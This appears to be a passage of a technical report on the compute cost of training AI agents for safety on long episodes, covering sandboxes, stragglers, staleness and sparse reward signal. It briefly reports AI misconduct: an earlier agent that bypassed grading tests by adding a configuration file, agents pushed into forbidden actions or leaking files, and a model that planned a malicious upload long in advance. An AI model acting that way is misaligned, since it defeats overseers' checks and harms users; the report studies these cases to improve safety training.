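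Blocking a sandbox's network access also adds little time. At Amazon, the blocking rules raised sandbox creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Making sure that the rules work is harder. In one check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the block. In another, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes. If it had reached a sandbox used for grading, it could have changed the agent's reward.

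Isolation can also change the result of an episode. Yan and colleagues tested 500 correct solutions to SWE-bench tasks under different conditions. Fifteen solutions passed under some conditions and failed under others, and 11 of those failed when the network was blocked. A safety team would have to check its tasks in the same way, or it may penalize an agent for a failure that the sandbox caused.

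The agent may interfere with the scoring. One of Amazon's earlier agents bypassed the tests by adding a configuration file, so the trainer now leaves such files out when it copies the agent's work to the second sandbox. Obtaining this extra sandbox took 4.5% to 6.8% of the time of a training step, and running the tests took another 8% to 11%, or 38% when the trainer ran two sets of tests.

Some safety tasks also need simulated users, such as those Asif and colleagues used to push agents towards forbidden actions. If a language model plays the user, the agent has to wait at every turn while that model decodes its text.

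### A judge that reads the whole episode

Tests can show whether a program works, but the safety of an agent's action may depend on much earlier steps, so the scorer needs the whole record of the episode.

Loye and colleagues used little compute for most of their scoring by having GPT-5.1 write a checklist for each task in advance. Simple programs then check, for instance, whether the agent called a required tool or passed an unsafe value to it. A judge model decides only whether the agent refused. This works well if the developer can foresee what might go wrong, which gets harder as episodes get longer.

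A judge model that reads the record once also takes little compute. Besta and colleagues point out that a reward model, which outputs only a score, needs a single forward pass over the finished sequence and generates almost no text. Gao and colleagues reserved four of their 32 GPUs for a reward model with 7 billion parameters and found them only 7.4% used. By the time breakdown above, generation took more than 50 times as much GPU time as judging. The reserved GPUs spent more time idle than judging. In a separate test with mathematics tasks, the team moved the reward model to a shared service and used the freed GPUs for the rollout, which shortened it from 158 to 77 seconds.

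The cost rises quickly with a more capable judge or a more careful procedure. These are estimates for episodes of 32,768 tokens, from the operation counts of the Llama models and a rate of 500 trillion operations per second:

| Judge and procedure | GPU-seconds per episode |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, reads each episode once | 1.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, reads each episode once | 12 |
| 70 billion parameters, compares all pairs in a group of four | 45 |
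| 70 billion parameters, compares all pairs in a group of eight | 104 |

Comparing pairs, as Agarwal and colleagues did for groups of four, takes more compute because each episode is processed repeatedly and putting two long episodes in one prompt increases the compute needed for attention. In a run like *ROLLART*'s, comparing pairs in groups of four would take about as much GPU time as generating the episodes, and in groups of eight more than twice as much.

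These figures leave out any reasoning the judge writes before its verdict. It would have to decode that reasoning with a very long record in its KV cache. The figures also assume one verdict per episode. A judge that assesses every step can locate when an agent went wrong, but Besta and colleagues note that this may take many forward passes instead of one.

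## Waiting for the slowest episode

In synchronous training, the simplest form of RL, the GPUs generate every episode in the batch, the scorer grades them, and the trainer updates the weights before the next rollout begins. Every episode comes from the current version of the model, as common RL algorithms assume, but a single slow episode, or straggler, delays the whole batch.

Suppose eight GPUs generate 64 episodes, eight on each. Of these, 63 take 5 minutes and one takes 40. After 5 minutes, seven GPUs have nothing to do for the remaining 35, so 245 of the 320 GPU-minutes (77%) are idle. The eighth GPU is working, but on one episode instead of eight. If we count places for episodes rather than whole GPUs, the loss is:

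idle share = 1 − average duration / longest duration

Episodes here average about 5.5 minutes, so the idle share is 86%. If all 64 episodes took 40 minutes, no place would be idle. Much of the compute time that a long episode adds is therefore idle time caused by running it alongside short ones.

### How uneven real batches are

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, code and judge-scored tasks with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. The 75th percentile of response length was about 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest responses reached the limit.

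In *BatchGen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) generated 256 responses at a time with DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20 GPUs. The last eight or fewer responses, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30% to 80% of the rollout time, and at least half the GPUs were idle by then. Their system spread these responses over the idle GPUs and switched to 8-bit numbers, but this shortened the rollout by only 5% to 10%. Extra GPUs do little to speed up one long response because the model still has to generate its tokens one after another.

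Agent episodes also vary in how long they take. Gao and colleagues found in *ROSE* that three quarters of the episodes on a game and on household tasks finished in the first 30% of the rollout time. An agent may also be slow because it is waiting for a tool, not because it writes a lot. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out that scheduling by length can't remove these delays in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey that compares 80 methods.

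To train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model with RL, the Allen Institute for AI used 20 servers to generate responses and 8 for training, and the trainer still spent 75% of its time waiting for data. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, and the limit was 32,000. By the formula above, up to 54% of the generating capacity would have been idle if each batch had to finish before the next could start. The institute's system avoided this idle time, so the trainer waited mainly because there was so much text to generate.

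### Refilling empty places

Continuous batching starts the next queued prompt as soon as an episode finishes, which keeps the GPUs fully loaded while prompts are waiting. In synchronous training, the queue runs out near the end of every batch, and the slowest episode still ends up running alone.

Olmo 3 therefore combined it with in-flight updates. The generating GPUs load new weights without stopping the responses in progress and keep the existing KV caches. They no longer have to wait for every response to finish, but a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

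In a test on two A100 servers, continuous batching raised generation speed from 881 to 975 tokens per second, better threading then raised it to 1,358, and in-flight updates raised it to 2,949. The developers saw no loss of accuracy from in-flight updates. The 11% gain from continuous batching is much smaller than an idle share of 54% would suggest. Software overhead explains part of the gap, since the first version of continuous batching was slower than static batching until engineers added a thread that kept the queue full. Counting empty places in the batch also overstates the loss, because the remaining responses run faster when fewer of them share the memory bandwidth.

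### Stopping early and resuming later

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, set unfinished responses aside instead of waiting for them:

1. Start more responses than the batch needs, for example 512 for a batch of 256.
2. Stop all generation when 256 are complete.
3. Update the model on those and store the unfinished ones.
4. In the next step, resume the stored responses before starting new ones.

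In a typical run, about 40% of the tokens in a step came from text carried over from earlier steps. No response needed more than five versions of the model to finish.

The team compared accuracy with and without partial rollouts in 12 pairs of runs, all on mathematics. Accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher on average with partial rollouts, but two pairs with the smaller model on one dataset account for most of that gain. In the other ten pairs, accuracy was 0.4 points higher on average, though in four of them it fell by up to 1.6 points. The results are good evidence that training on moderately old tokens does little harm in mathematics, but only weak evidence that it helps.

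Using this method with agents requires storing the text and keeping the sandbox running until the episode resumes. That wait may be longer than the sandbox's idle limit.

Truncation, which cuts every response at a fixed limit and never resumes it, is simpler and can save a lot of compute. According to Gholipour and colleagues, the developers of DeepScaleR raised the limit in stages from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens and used about 3,800 A100-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for an entire run at full length. But truncation changes the objective, since the model learns to do well within the limit.

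### Putting long responses together

*RollPacker* stays synchronous and changes only which responses run together. In its standard setting, a batch needs 128 prompts with eight responses each. The system starts 25% more of both, which makes 160 prompts with ten responses each. A prompt is finished when eight of its responses are complete, and the round ends when 128 prompts are finished. The other 32 go into a queue. After four short rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts, and the system runs them in one long round where every response may continue to the limit.

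Accuracy during training was nearly identical to that of ordinary synchronous training. Gao and colleagues warn that leaving out long prompts altogether would distort the training data, and the queue ensures that every prompt is eventually used. But in a short round, the trainer never receives the two slowest of a prompt's ten responses, so some bias towards short responses remains.

*SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the model on the short responses as soon as enough have arrived, then generates the longer ones with the updated model. One mode discards unfinished text and restarts the prompt with the new weights. The other keeps the text and the probability the model gave each token, and resumes from there.

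Long responses are the most likely to be interrupted, which would shift the training data towards short ones. To prevent this, the system loads no new prompts until it has finished all those in the current group. The idle share fell from 74% to under 6%, and the models scored 3.9% to 18.4% better on mathematics tests after training on the same amount of data. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so part of this improvement may come from training on easier problems before harder ones.

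Sorting the whole dataset by predicted length works poorly when generation and training run at the same time. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the short batches at the start fill the trainer's queue, and the long ones later leave it empty. The paper's scheduler still groups responses of similar length, but it alternates between short and long batches.

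### Training while episodes are still running

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate episodes continuously while others update the model. Some of the episodes are then stale, meaning that they come from an older version. *Bidirectional Resource Scheduling for Disaggregated and Asynchronous RL Post-Training* (2026) defines the distance as:

staleness = version being updated − version that generated the episode

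An episode from version 12 that the trainer uses to update version 14 has a staleness of 2. Most systems set an upper bound on staleness. The trainer no longer waits for any particular slow episode, but it waits whenever too few episodes within the bound are ready.

AReaL, a widely used system of this type, interrupts episodes in progress when new weights arrive, then continues them with the new weights. *ROLLART*, by Gao and colleagues, aborts episodes that exceed the bound.

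The table lists the measured gains of all these methods. veRL is an open-source RL library that many teams use as a baseline.

| Method | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching, Olmo 3 | Static batching | 1.11 |
| In-flight updates, Olmo 3 | The same system without them | 2.17 |
| *APRIL* | The same RL algorithm without partial rollouts | 1.09 to 1.50 (generation only) |
| *RollPacker*, grouping by length only | veRL, limit of 8,000 tokens | 1.30 |
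| The same | veRL, limit of 16,000 tokens | 1.48 |
| The same | veRL, limit of 32,000 tokens | 2.21 |
| *RollPacker*, whole system | veRL | 2.03 to 2.56 |
| AReaL | Synchronous training | Up to 2.77 |
| *ROLLART*, staleness of at most 1 | A strong synchronous baseline | 2.05 |
| The same | Training always one batch behind | 1.35 |
| The same | AReaL | 1.31 |

The AReaL figure comes from *Relax* (2026), a later system of the same type. *ROLLART*'s advantage over AReaL comes largely from assigning each task to the type of GPU that suits it, so it is weak evidence about how to handle staleness. *RollPacker*'s results show that a synchronous system can recover much of the lost time, and that grouping by length helps more as the length limit rises.

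*Seer* (2025) found that the tail of slowest episodes can take nearly half of the rollout time. It notes that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it gives the best convergence and stable rewards.

### What the model learns from older episodes

RL corrects for staleness with a ratio for each token:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability when the token was generated

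The correction gives more weight to tokens that the current model would choose more often than the old one did, and less weight to those it would choose less often. Exact correction is impractical for long episodes. If every token in a 10,000-token response were 1.001 times as likely under the current model, the whole response would be about 22,000 times as likely and would dominate the update. Trainers therefore usually correct each token separately and limit how far its probability ratio can move the update, which keeps training stable but makes the correction approximate.

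Small amounts of staleness seem to do little harm. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports about 60% more throughput with asynchronous than with synchronous training, and no drop in performance on the tasks tested. In the *ROLLART* tests, raising the staleness bound from 1 to 2 sped up learning at first, but later scores took slightly longer to reach.

*RLAX* (2025) describes a case with much looser bounds. Raising the age limit for episodes from 16 to 32 versions shortened the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, and the model gained more reward per hour. But with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten training samples, high staleness slowed learning. The developers recommend a trial run for each new workload.

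Instability is the more serious risk. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that with a fixed limit on the ratios, training becomes more fragile as staleness grows. Tightening the limit for older data gave better results when staleness was high.

Staleness and length are also easy to confuse. In *DORA* (2026), responses from the current version of the model passed 58.9% of the time, and responses from the previous version passed 55.6%. The older responses were 47% longer at the median, because a long response is more likely to still be running when new weights arrive. The gap in pass rates disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. This shows that the older responses were as good as the new ones, but it doesn't show that a model learns equally well from them.

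Gholipour and colleagues conclude that nobody has established how quality changes with staleness for any type of task. Most teams choose one staleness bound and report results only for that bound.

### Short episodes arrive first

Asynchronous training can also change the mix of episodes, because the short ones finish first when a run starts and fill the early batches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes countering this by limiting how many episodes from each dataset run at once and discarding some of the short episodes that come back early. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several batches' worth of episodes before the first update, so that long ones had time to finish. The developers then sorted the stored episodes by length and sampled across the range.

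If a strict staleness bound counts from the model version that started an episode, an episode that lasts longer than the permitted number of updates can never reach the trainer. This can exclude long episodes throughout training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes a more selective rule that separates updates made while an episode is being generated from those made while it waits to be used. The rule counts the waiting updates in full, but adjusts the penalty for the generation updates according to how far the model has drifted on the text already written. On mathematics tasks, this gave better results than asynchronous training without a filter and kept most of the speed.

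Long episodes can lose influence even after they reach the trainer. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) studies web agents trained with a version of the GRPO loss that divides each episode's contribution by its length, so each token in a long failed episode counts for less than a token in a short one. The agents learned to take more steps, and their responses at each step grew by about a third. Dividing by a constant instead removed the problem. Test scores were almost the same either way, so they would not have shown the change in behaviour.

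### Why this may matter more for safety

None of these works tests whether losing long episodes weakens safety training, so this concern is an inference. It is strongest for violations that come late in a run. In the simulated conversations by Asif and colleagues, for example, cutting every episode after turn 11 would have missed about half of the forbidden actions.

Group sampling can worsen the loss of training signal from dropping slow episodes. Suppose a model attempts a task four times. Three attempts finish quickly and safely and score 1, while the fourth runs for a long time, leaks a file and scores 0. The fourth score is below the group average of 0.75, so training makes the leak less likely. If the system drops the fourth attempt because it is slow, the remaining scores all equal their average, and the group has no effect on the model.

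Restarting an interrupted task can still lose a late violation from the data, because the new attempt may be short and safe. *RollPacker*'s long rounds and *SortedRL*'s mode that discards unfinished text both generate new responses for interrupted prompts. Resuming the original episode keeps the late violation in the data.

Some systems, including DeepSeek's, keep a long episode but exclude its most outdated tokens from the loss. Those tokens are at the beginning, where the agent may have made its decision. In the run that Anthropic described, Claude Mythos 5 decided on its malicious upload more than a thousand actions before publishing it. Training on only the recent part of such a run would discourage the upload but give no direct signal about the earlier decision.

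How much a safety team loses to waiting depends on what else is in the batch. Even the longest of the conversations that ended in a violation had fewer turns than a typical software-repair task, so those conversations would be stragglers in a batch of one-turn refusals but not in a batch of software-repair tasks.

Gholipour and colleagues say that stopping episodes early works well in mathematics, where an early mistake usually leads to a wrong answer, but may discard useful signal when the reward depends on a late action. One method that trains on truncated text has failed on tasks of the second kind.

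A safety team could measure the effect by letting a random sample of dropped episodes run to the end and comparing their violation rate with that of accepted episodes. The sample is necessary because an aborted episode doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

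## How many short examples one long episode costs

A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours has to give up some short safety examples to add one long one. For SFT, the developer can calculate how many with the two-term formula. For RL, the developer has to measure this from actual runs, because the formula leaves out slow generation and waiting.

### The exchange rate for supervised fine-tuning

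An example of s tokens takes s × (6N + 6·L·d·s) operations. Dividing the total for a long example by the total for a short one gives:

exchange rate = (long / short) × (1 + long / c) / (1 + short / c)

Here c is the crossover length N/(L·d), about 61,000 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. An example of 32,768 tokens is 65.5 times as long as one of 500, and attention makes each of its tokens take 1.52 times as much compute, so it takes as much compute as 100 short examples. An example of 131,072 tokens is 262 times as long and takes 3.12 times as much compute per token, so it takes as much as about 820 short examples.

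| Model and length of the short example | One example of 32,768 tokens | One example of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 500 tokens | 100 | 820 |
| Llama 8B, 300 tokens | 170 | 1,370 |
| Llama 8B, 1,000 tokens | 50 | 410 |
| Llama 405B, 500 tokens | 76 | 440 |
| Llama 8B with full attention in 8 of 32 layers, 500 tokens | 74 | 400 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 500 tokens | 190 | 2,240 |

The number of short examples that use as much compute as one long episode depends about as much on the length of the short example as on the model. The number is highest for the mixture-of-experts model, where attention compute exceeds parameter compute at a relatively short context length.

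In the *LongLoRA* timings, training all the weights of Llama2-7B for the same number of steps took 5.4 times as long at 32,768 tokens as at 8,192, close to the 5.6 times that the formula predicts.

For DPO, the rate is about the same if the trainer processes the history separately for each response. It falls by roughly half if the two responses share one copy of the history, because sharing saves much less of the work on a short pair, which has little history.

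A long example may also teach less per GPU-hour than the rate suggests. If it ends in a single decision, the model learns from a response of perhaps 200 tokens, while a hundred short examples with responses of that length contain 20,000 target tokens. Agent records teach more per GPU-hour when they contain good choices at many steps, because each of those choices can be a target.

Training a small model on long examples costs little. Bekman and colleagues measured 17 GPU-seconds for a sequence of 32,000 tokens, so one pass over a thousand such examples takes 4.7 GPU-hours. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 per hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At the new price, the pass costs about $21.

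### What each stage cost for Olmo 3

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured GPU-hours and energy for every training stage of the Olmo 3 models. The Instruct versions answer directly, while the Think versions write out long reasoning first. These are the GPU-hours of the final runs:

| Stage | 7B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Instruct | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
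| SFT | 167 | 2,409 | 647 | 18,070 |
| DPO | 225 | 286 | 775 | 661 |
| RL, generation | 3,305 | 4,880 | 2,853 | 68,500 |
| RL, updates | 472 | 4,880 | 2,853 | 27,400 |

The SFT figure for 32B Think covers two runs that the team merged. The Instruct models started from the Think models' SFT, so their own SFT was in addition to that.

Excluding that shared stage, post-training for 32B Think used 17 times as much energy as for 32B Instruct. Generating responses for RL accounted for 87% of that energy. A round of generation took about eight times as long as the update that followed.

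SFT of the 7B Think model processed 9.4 million tokens per GPU-hour. In RL, the trainer received 0.9 million tokens per GPU-hour of generation and updates combined, so each token took about 11 times as much GPU time. For the 32B model, the factor was about 12.5.

Counting hyperparameter searches, failed runs and comparisons of data mixtures, the project used 14 times as many GPU-hours for SFT as the final SFT runs alone, 35 times as many for DPO and 12 times as many for RL. A safety team that wants to find out how many long examples to include faces a similar multiplier. For a thousand long SFT examples, multiplying the $21 cost of a final run by 14 still gives only about $300.

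### Episodes per GPU-hour

In *ROLLART*, Gao and colleagues profiled agent training of Qwen3-8B on software repair, using batches of 128 on 32 GPUs. A successful step took 366 seconds, which works out to 39 episodes per GPU-hour. A step with failed environments took 513 seconds, which lowers the rate to 28. The batch size counts episodes, not tasks, because the trainer waits until a buffer holds 128 finished trajectories.

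Group sampling repeats each task, so a GPU-hour covers fewer different tasks. Gao and colleagues used groups of eight in their main experiments. If they did so in this run too, a GPU-hour covered about five tasks, or 3.5 with failing environments.

Other measurements from Gao and colleagues and from Morrison and colleagues allow a comparison. For some of them only the rollout time is known, so those rates leave out the update:

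| Training | Includes the update | Episodes per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, software repair | Yes | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, software repair | No | 57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software repair | No | 44 to 47 |
| Qwen3-32B, software repair | No | About 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics in fewer than five turns | No | At least 490 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, single-turn reasoning | Yes | Up to 89 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, single-turn reasoning | Yes | 13 |

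The mathematics rate excludes the GPUs that ran the judge. The Olmo 3 rates are rough because they come from dividing the trainer's tokens by the average response length. Even so, the table suggests that the number of turns is a poor guide to compute use, since single-turn RL also takes a lot of compute when each response runs to 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

Short refusals take far less compute, though they weren't measured in any of these runs. With Llama 8B, generating a 400-token response takes about 0.04 GPU-seconds at 10,000 tokens per second, the rate that memory bandwidth allows for many short episodes. Updating the model on a 500-token episode takes another 0.05 GPU-seconds at 500 trillion operations per second. One GPU-hour would therefore cover about 40,000 episodes, but a real system might reach only a tenth of that, or 4,000. One software-repair episode uses as much GPU time as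 100 to 1,000 short ones.

At Nebius's price and 39 episodes per GPU-hour, an episode costs 11 cents and a group of eight costs about 90 cents. Chinese prices are lower. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a Beijing buyer bid 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on October 12, 2026. For eight GPUs, that is about 15 yuan, or a little over $2, per GPU-hour. An episode would then cost about 6 cents.

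Each of these sums is small, but RL runs use many episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. The same number of software-repair episodes with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 135,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $600,000 at Nebius's price.

### One score, however long the episode

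Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares how much information SFT and RL provide, in bits. With SFT, the amount grows with the number of tokens. With policy-gradient RL, the family of methods that includes GRPO, the amount is fixed per episode, and is at most one bit if the score is pass or fail. When episodes contain thousands of tokens, RL provides about a thousand times less information per token than SFT.

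In one of Thinking Machines' RL experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each could yield at most 320,000 bits, or one per answer. The smallest LoRA adapter for Llama 8B has 3 million parameters, so it should have room for everything the model learns, and it matched full fine-tuning in the experiment.

The gap in information per token between RL and pretraining widens as tasks get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an agent at the limit of its abilities may generate over a million tokens to get one bit of information, while a single token late in pretraining provides about three bits. The essay treats both figures as upper limits on what a model could learn and notes that partial credit could raise the limit for RL, though perhaps by only a few useful bits.

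*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL often brings large gains to language models within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, even though it provides few bits per token. The blog post, which calls itself speculative, argues that this is because the one bit from an RL episode concerns the outcome the developer cares about, while most of the information in an SFT example concerns wording that has no bearing on success.

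In an experiment that fits this explanation, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*). RL raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, but SFT raised it only to 83%. With so little room to store what it learns, the model has to ignore irrelevant features of a response, and RL helps it do so because those features don't correlate with the score.

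These findings are good reasons not to use bits to convert between amounts of SFT and RL, but they don't favor long episodes over short ones. Both end in one score, and the long one takes a hundred times as much compute or more. The score is also harder to use after a long episode. The basic form of GRPO gives every token the model wrote the same advantage, so if one step in forty was harmful, training discourages the other 39 as well. This error averages out only over many more episodes.

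### When violations are rare

How much a pass-or-fail score can reveal depends on how predictable it is. *bits per sample*, a blog post on the efficiency of RL, gives the maximum for a pass rate of p:

bits per episode = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides the most information, an average of one bit per episode, when the pass rate is 50%. Safety training usually takes place at pass rates far from 50%. If an agent commits a violation in 2% of its episodes, each episode provides at most 0.14 bits on average.

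With GRPO, the loss takes the form of whole groups that have no effect because all their scores are equal. The chance that eight episodes all avoid a violation is 0.98⁸, or 85%. Gholipour and colleagues call such groups degenerate, since they consume their full generation budget without producing a signal. The table shows how the cost of a group with mixed scores grows as violations become rarer, at 39 episodes per GPU-hour:

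| Violation rate | Bits per episode, at most | Groups of eight with mixed scores | GPU-hours per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 26 |

At a rate of 2%, a thousand mixed groups take about 54,000 episodes and 1,360 GPU-hours, and cost about $6,100. Adding the experiments that precede a final run, in the same proportion as in Olmo 3's RL, would bring the total to about $75,000. At 4,000 per GPU-hour, 54,000 short episodes would take about 13 GPU-hours and cost about $60.

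Larger groups don't solve this. With 64 episodes per task, 73% of groups would contain a violation, but the number of violations per GPU-hour would stay the same. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a model whose violation rate falls from 2% to 0.2% needs ten times as many episodes to produce one violation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay raises the same difficulty for any task where a developer wants reliability above 99%.

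A mixed group is quite informative when it occurs. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves, for a common variant of GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, that a group's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the signal is strongest at a success rate of 50%, which is also where that standard deviation is highest. With one violation among eight episodes, the standard deviation is still 66% of its maximum, and GRPO discourages the violating episode seven times as strongly as it encourages each safe one.

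Groups whose episodes all get the same score also weaken the gradient from the other groups, because the loss is averaged over every episode in the batch. When Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, about 40% of groups ended with identical scores. At a violation rate of 2%, an unfiltered batch would shrink the gradient to 15% of what the mixed groups would give alone.

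Zhai and Wang try to recognise such groups before they finish. Their system compares the actions of the eight episodes after 10 of at most 30 steps, and stops the group if those actions are nearly identical. In four repeated experiments, training was 10.7% faster on average, and success on unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points.

This shortcut looks risky for safety, because violations may come late. Eight episodes can look alike at step 10 even if one of them later leaks a file. Olmo 3's developers used a more common filter when preparing prompts for RL, discarding those that the model already passed too often. A filter of this kind has a similar weakness, because it would discard a safety task on which the agent goes wrong only one time in fifty.

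The better remedy is to look for tasks where the model fails more often. Asif and colleagues measured a 22% failure rate for GPT-4o when simulated users pushed it towards forbidden actions. At that rate, 86% of groups of eight would have mixed scores. But this shifts training towards agents under pressure, and unprovoked violations remain rare.

Scores with more than two values also help, up to a point. A judge that ranks the episodes, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, will nearly always find some difference. But if all eight episodes are safe, the ranking probably reflects helpfulness or style rather than safety.

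Training can be even harder in the opposite case, when the model almost never takes the safe action. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when only the outcome is scored, the number of scored responses needed to improve significantly on the base model can grow exponentially in the worst case. A team in that position would do better to start with SFT on examples of the safe action.

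### From a fixed budget to short examples

A safety dataset has to cover many kinds of harm, many ways of asking for each, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If one long example uses as much compute as a hundred short ones, a developer who wants the widest coverage for a fixed number of GPU-hours will choose short ones.

A training budget large enough for 10,000 SFT examples of 500 tokens could cover 50 kinds of harm with 100 phrasings each, plus a harmless counterpart for every request. The same GPU time is enough for 100 examples of 32,768 tokens, or one phrasing and one counterpart for each kind of harm. At 131,072 tokens, it is enough for 12 examples, so most kinds of harm would be missing.

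A developer can also mix the two, spending half the GPU time on 5,000 short examples and the other half on 50 examples of 32,768 tokens. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the model would have learned from the other 5,000 short examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, 256 examples were enough for AdvBench. That is only one test, and a fairly easy one, but if returns diminish nearly as fast on others, halving a large set of short examples loses little coverage.

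GPU-hours usually aren't what limits SFT of a small model, though the argument also assumes they are. Eight H100s provide 1,344 GPU-hours in a week, enough for one pass over about 280,000 examples of 32,000 tokens. Few teams could collect that many. Generating each example takes about 63 GPU-seconds at the rollout rate for Qwen3-8B, compared with 17 for a training pass on it. Using a stronger model to generate the examples would take even more GPU time, and someone would still have to check the results.

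The limit matters for RL, where the same week of computing is enough for about 53,000 software-repair episodes. Groups of eight would cover 6,600 tasks, and at a violation rate of 2%, only about 990 of those tasks would produce any training signal.

Large developers face a different calculation, because safety data is only part of what they train on. If 5% of the SFT compute for Olmo 3 32B Instruct had gone to short safety examples, they would have used 32 GPU-hours. Lengthening a tenth of them to 32,768 tokens would add about 320 GPU-hours if each long example took as much compute as 100 short ones. That would increase compute for the SFT stage by about 50%, but it would add only 0.03% to the 1.13 million GPU-hours of the model's final training runs.

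Developers accept such compute requirements when they expect better capabilities. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters on agent records that average 45,000 tokens. For a model built like Qwen3-30B-A3B, training on one record of that length takes about as much compute as training on 320 short examples. The laboratory wanted the model to match trillion-parameter models on long tasks, and it did so on several benchmarks.

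The unit of the budget can matter as much as its size. This is how many long examples a developer gets in exchange for 10,000 short ones of 500 tokens:

| What the budget fixes | Examples of 32,768 tokens | Examples of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Number of tokens | 153 | 38 |
| GPU-hours for SFT, Llama 8B | 100 | 12 |
| GPU-hours for RL, software repair | 10 to 100 | – |

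The RL row uses the measured rate for episodes of at most 32,768 tokens and the estimate for short ones.

A limit on the number of examples gives a team no reason to keep them short. Such a limit makes sense when the main expense is paying people to write and review the data, although long examples also take longer to review. A limit on tokens strongly favours short examples, but it still understates the compute that long ones need, by about a third at 32,768 tokens and two thirds at 131,072. Teams that share GPUs with other training stages are more likely to have a limit on GPU-hours. Replacing all 10,000 short SFT examples with ones of about 32,000 tokens would raise one pass from roughly half a GPU-hour to 47.

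## How long developers' safety training data is, and the reasons they give

A fixed compute budget favours short safety examples, but developers may have chosen them for other reasons. Several developers describe their training data in enough detail to compare what they did with the reasons they give.

### Early decisions to keep training short

Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Turbo with RL only on short instructions, although the model can read up to a million tokens. In the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team explains that RL on long tasks takes a lot of computation and that few reward models could score such tasks properly. The team also reports that RL on short instructions still brought the model's behaviour in long contexts much closer to what people prefer.

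Both reasons concern RL in general, but they apply to safety too, because harmlessness was one of the six criteria for labelling the responses that trained the reward model. The others were truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and lack of bias. Cost therefore helped keep safety training short in this case, along with training on the other five criteria.

The Qwen team restricted length less in SFT than in RL. Qwen2.5-Turbo's second SFT stage mixed short instructions with long ones of up to 262,144 tokens. This difference is consistent with the greater computation RL requires. Qwen2.5's RL samples eight responses per prompt, which takes roughly 11 to 16 times as much computation as one SFT example of the same length if the model processes the prompt separately for each response.

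In Turbo's SFT, "short" meant anything up to 32,768 tokens, which would be enough for many agent runs. Most examples were probably far shorter, since the team notes that responses in post-training often stayed under 2,000 tokens.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, describe a similar choice for models with a context of a million tokens. Their preference pairs had at most 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of that context. They don't mention cost at this point. They argue that the short pairs were sufficient, and they support this with scores on LongBench-Chat, a test of answers to long inputs:

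| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

The scores show that short pairs helped with long inputs. They don't show whether long pairs would have added anything, because the comparison has no model trained on long pairs. They are also very weak evidence about safety, because the pairs came from an earlier stage of Qwen2.5's training that concentrated on mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic. The Qwen team chose these subjects because they have standard answers but are hard for a reward model to assess.

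For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta similarly made long-context data 0.1% of its SFT mix and used short-context data for preference optimisation. It did so because it saw no harm to long-context performance, which is a reason based on results rather than compute.

### Safety data in Nemotron 3

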